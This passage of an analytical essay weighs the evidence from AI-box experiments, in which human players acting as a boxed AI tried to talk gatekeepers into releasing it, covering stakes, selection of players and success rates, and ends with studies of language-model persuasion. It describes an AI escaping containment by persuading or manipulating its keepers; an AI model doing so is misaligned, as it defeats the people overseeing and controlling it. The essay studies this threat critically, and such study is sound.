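Small stakes and weak resolve are the most likely rival explanation, since they don't require anyone to have deceived others or bent the rules. Russell stood to lose $10 and a little pride. He knew that nobody would die if he opened the box, which would have made it easier to concede a point he couldn't answer. Admitting defeat to the whole list must have been somewhat embarrassing, so he probably didn't give in on a whim. But a keeper who believed that opening the box could kill everyone would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

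Arenamontanus wanted somebody to run the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

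## Did later games give the same result?

David McFadzean's game in July 2002 ended as Russell's had, with the gatekeeper opening the box. It was in one way a harder test, because McFadzean knew about Russell's defeat and had already decided that it didn't prove anything. In his 2008 account, Yudkowsky says he asked McFadzean whether even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade him. McFadzean thought about it seriously and said he couldn't imagine anything such an AI could say that would work. They agreed on a $20 bet. *AI-box experiment* cites a message McFadzean sent to SL4 on 5 July for the result, and says that neither of the first two gatekeepers risked his own money.

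McFadzean also kept talking for longer than the rules required. Yudkowsky told Hal Finney that the game had lasted "around four hours total, I think", but McFadzean could have logged off after two hours with the AI still in its box. Perhaps he was already half persuaded, or perhaps he was enjoying the argument. A real keeper who thought the conversation was dangerous would have had good reason to leave.

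So Russell's decision was not a one-off, and a gatekeeper who had heard about one release could still let the AI out. But McFadzean's game had the same AI party, the same mailing list and similarly trivial stakes. If something about those conditions made release easy, it would have affected both games.

### Playing for thousands of dollars

Yudkowsky disclosed in 2008 that he had played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. People had begun offering him large sums, such as $5,000, if he could talk them into letting him out. He was tempted by the money and accepted after checking that they could afford to lose it.

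Russell would have earned $10 by refusing, whereas the later gatekeepers would have to pay if they gave in. That answers part of the complaint that Russell had no serious reason to hold out. The later gatekeepers had a good reason, and two of the three held out.

However, these two players also differed from the people Yudkowsky had designed the game for, who were sure that no words could move them. He thought the two were merely curious, not "sincerely convinced" that a transhuman AI would fail. So his two defeats don't vindicate the confident person in his imaginary dialogue, since the players who beat him were apparently less confident than McFadzean, who had lost.

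A LessWrong commenter who claimed to have been the gatekeeper in the game Yudkowsky won wrote that they had gone in intending to be indifferent to the stakes and wanting to see his methods. The commenter doubted that he could beat anyone with a meaningful motive from outside the game, whether money or status, and thought the win had made him overconfident about the two challenges he went on to lose.

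This account is damaging if it is accurate, because a person who plays to see how the trick works has a reason to let the conversation continue but little reason to care how it ends. It also fits Russell and McFadzean well, since they had only small sums to gain by refusing.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, a reader suggested that larger stakes would make Yudkowsky lose more often. Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who kept the AI in, replied that he would not have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than playing properly and finding out what would happen. He wrote that he was too immersed in the game to think about the money, and that if there had been an earthquake, he would probably have worked it into the scene before leaving the keyboard.

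Wallace won while taking the question of releasing the AI seriously throughout the game, but *AI-box experiment* quotes him as saying, "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". People don't always know why they refused something, and the prospect of losing thousands of dollars may have influenced Wallace more than he noticed. Still, his account is the best evidence that someone can listen to Yudkowsky in good faith for a whole game and say no.

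Wallace also said that there had been "no cheap tricks" and that both players had kept to the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. Wallace, who had beaten Yudkowsky, thus backed up Yudkowsky's assurance of fair play, but only for their own game.

Yudkowsky stopped after the second defeat. He wrote that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose, and that the desperate effort had wrecked him for that day and the next. He added in the same comments that going all-out against somebody meant practising abilities he didn't think he ought to practise.

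### Three releases in five games

Yudkowsky's full record is three releases in five games, or 60%. The exact method used earlier gives a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 95% for his underlying success rate. The lower end was about 16% after the first two games, so the next three hardly changed it and mainly showed that he did not always win.

Even this wide interval is narrower than it should be. The five gatekeepers were volunteers, not a random sample, and the later ones had to be rich enough to lose thousands of dollars. The calculation also assumes that Yudkowsky had the same chance in every game, but the stakes changed partway through, and he had presumably learned something from the earlier games. He chose when to stop, too, and a player who quits because he has started losing ends with a worse record, on average, than one who fixes the number of games in advance.

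Gatekeepers released the AI in both games played for small sums and in one of the three played for large sums. This only suggests that having more money at stake makes gatekeepers more determined to refuse, though I suspect few people would be surprised if it did. If the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both small-stakes games would still end in release three times out of ten.

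Many readers have heard only about the two wins. Yudkowsky's page on the experiment lists those, and *AI-box experiment* criticizes him for never adding the later games, although he has changed the page in other ways. He reported the defeats himself in a public essay, so he was hardly hiding them, but a casual visitor to the page would still learn only about the two wins.

### Did he only beat his followers?

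*AI-box experiment* makes the sharper criticism that Yudkowsky beat "his own acolytes" and lost to outsiders. If so, the games would mostly measure how much his admirers trusted him.

Public information about the players doesn't support such a neat division. Russell and McFadzean belonged to Yudkowsky's circle in that they took part in his mailing list, but both played because they disagreed with him about the question the game was meant to test. Yudkowsky described McFadzean as better known in the community than Russell. The commenter who claimed the third release thought Yudkowsky would lose to anybody with a proper motive, which is not something an acolyte would say. Of the two gatekeepers who won, Wallace knew Yudkowsky's work well enough to answer questions under one of his essays. The usual accounts of the games don't identify the other. The same article elsewhere calls the gatekeepers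 "random people who challenge Yudkowsky", which is hard to reconcile with its own charge.

A weaker version of the criticism is probably right. All the gatekeepers whose backgrounds are at all clear moved in circles where people took superintelligent AI seriously, and someone who finds the subject silly might be much harder to persuade. But both Wallace and Russell moved in those circles, so this cannot explain why only one of them refused.

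### Games that other people played

Justin Corwin's series of games is the best reason to doubt that the AI's wins depended on a talent peculiar to Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Corwin played the AI 26 times with no time limit, and many of his gatekeepers, though not all, let him out. He reported the series on SL4 and, unlike Yudkowsky, gave part of a transcript.

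The important difference is that Corwin approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's came to him. Corwin's approach removes people who volunteer because they want to see the trick, but also those who volunteer because they are certain they can refuse. His games are therefore better evidence of how ordinary people respond to a persuasive prisoner than of whether firm resolve can protect someone.

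A commenter in a 2013 LessWrong discussion remembered what was probably this series, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". The commenter recalled that the gatekeepers likely came from outside the LessWrong community and that all but one released the AI. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian woman who thought the field of artificial intelligence was immoral and, past a certain point, would not discuss the matter. If that is right, Corwin succeeded in about 96% of his games, far more often than Yudkowsky, which would suggest that people outside Yudkowsky's circle are not especially hard to persuade. I would not put much weight on a half-remembered figure, but the one refusal is interesting because the woman, unlike Wallace, seems to have won by declining to treat the question as open.

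The most carefully documented later player is a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. The gatekeeper had approached that game as a battle of wits for bragging rights, but afterwards called it "emotionally wrecking" and did not want to play again soon. In September 2013, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported two victories for Tuxedage. The title is a little misleading, because only one of them was an escape. Tuxedage won that game as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and won the other as the gatekeeper by keeping in an AI played by Fjoelsvider.

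Tuxedage lost two more games later that month and won another two by the end of December, for a stated record of three wins and three losses. The individual reports match that record only if it excludes the game Tuxedage played as gatekeeper. Tuxedage therefore escaped in three games out of six, which is close to Yudkowsky's three out of five and almost as uninformative, since the exact 95% interval for the escape rate is about 12% to 88%.

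SoundLogic's defeat is more informative than the tally. Before the game, SoundLogic said they couldn't imagine what sort of argument might move them and were curious to find out. A similar state of mind led to the 2002 experiment. Tuxedage played under stricter rules than Yudkowsky's. These rules barred the gatekeeper from multitasking or typing "k" after every message without reading it. A third person read the log and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. This check, which nobody did for Russell's game, rules out the crudest suspicions, such as a secret payment in the chat or a game that never took place.

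Somebody later asked SoundLogic whether they still stood by the decision, and after a fair bit of thought SoundLogic said no. They didn't consider it a momentary lapse, because it had lasted quite a while, and suggested that Tuxedage had induced a kind of phase in which letting the AI out seemed right. A temporary change of mind is still enough to free an AI, since nobody can put it back once it is out. But it differs from being convinced by a good argument, and we can't tell from Russell's bare announcement which of the two happened to him.

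Tuxedage said that winning as the AI was "ridiculously easy" compared with what most people assume but also held, somewhat at odds with this, that the gatekeeper should win by default and that exceptions were statistical anomalies. When a challenger complained that people kept letting the AI out, Tuxedage replied that, of the many games played, only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had won as the AI, and then added one other victory in a correction. This count apparently left out Corwin's series. Because there is no complete list of games, nobody can say how many little-known failures there were alongside the successes that people talk about.

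In other games, some gatekeepers have released the AI and others have not. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another gatekeeper who stayed past the required time, releasing an AI player called Ra after well over two hours. In 2022 a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil kept the AI in, partly by treating whatever the other player produced as prepared beforehand.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI's success rate at about half and finds this hard to believe. It argues that if Yudkowsky had such power over people who have decided to refuse, he should also be able to talk his way out of a real prison, and it considers it highly doubtful that he could do so in a few hours. This is a fair challenge to the games, though a prison's checks on its guards may explain much of the difference between persuading a player and persuading a guard.

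### Persuasion by language models

Researchers can now measure how persuasive an AI is without asking a person to play its part. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes a study by a large international group in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, was better than human persuaders at leading people towards both correct and false answers. The result for false answers matters more for the box, because it means the model's advantage did not depend on being right. But people answering a question normally want to get it right and have no reason to resist advice that sounds informed, whereas a gatekeeper knows the AI is trying to get out and has decided in advance not to release it.

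An earlier experiment, described by Nieman Lab, used beliefs that people were more attached to. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated how strongly they believed an AI's summary of it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss either that theory with the AI, over three rounds, or a neutral topic. These ratings can register a partial change. A hypothetical participant whose rating fell from 90 to 60 out of 100 would believe the theory much less strongly, but would still believe it. A gatekeeper who changed their mind that much but still refused would have kept the AI in the box. A closer test would put a language model in the AI party's place, against gatekeepers who had publicly committed themselves to refusing and would lose real money if they gave in.
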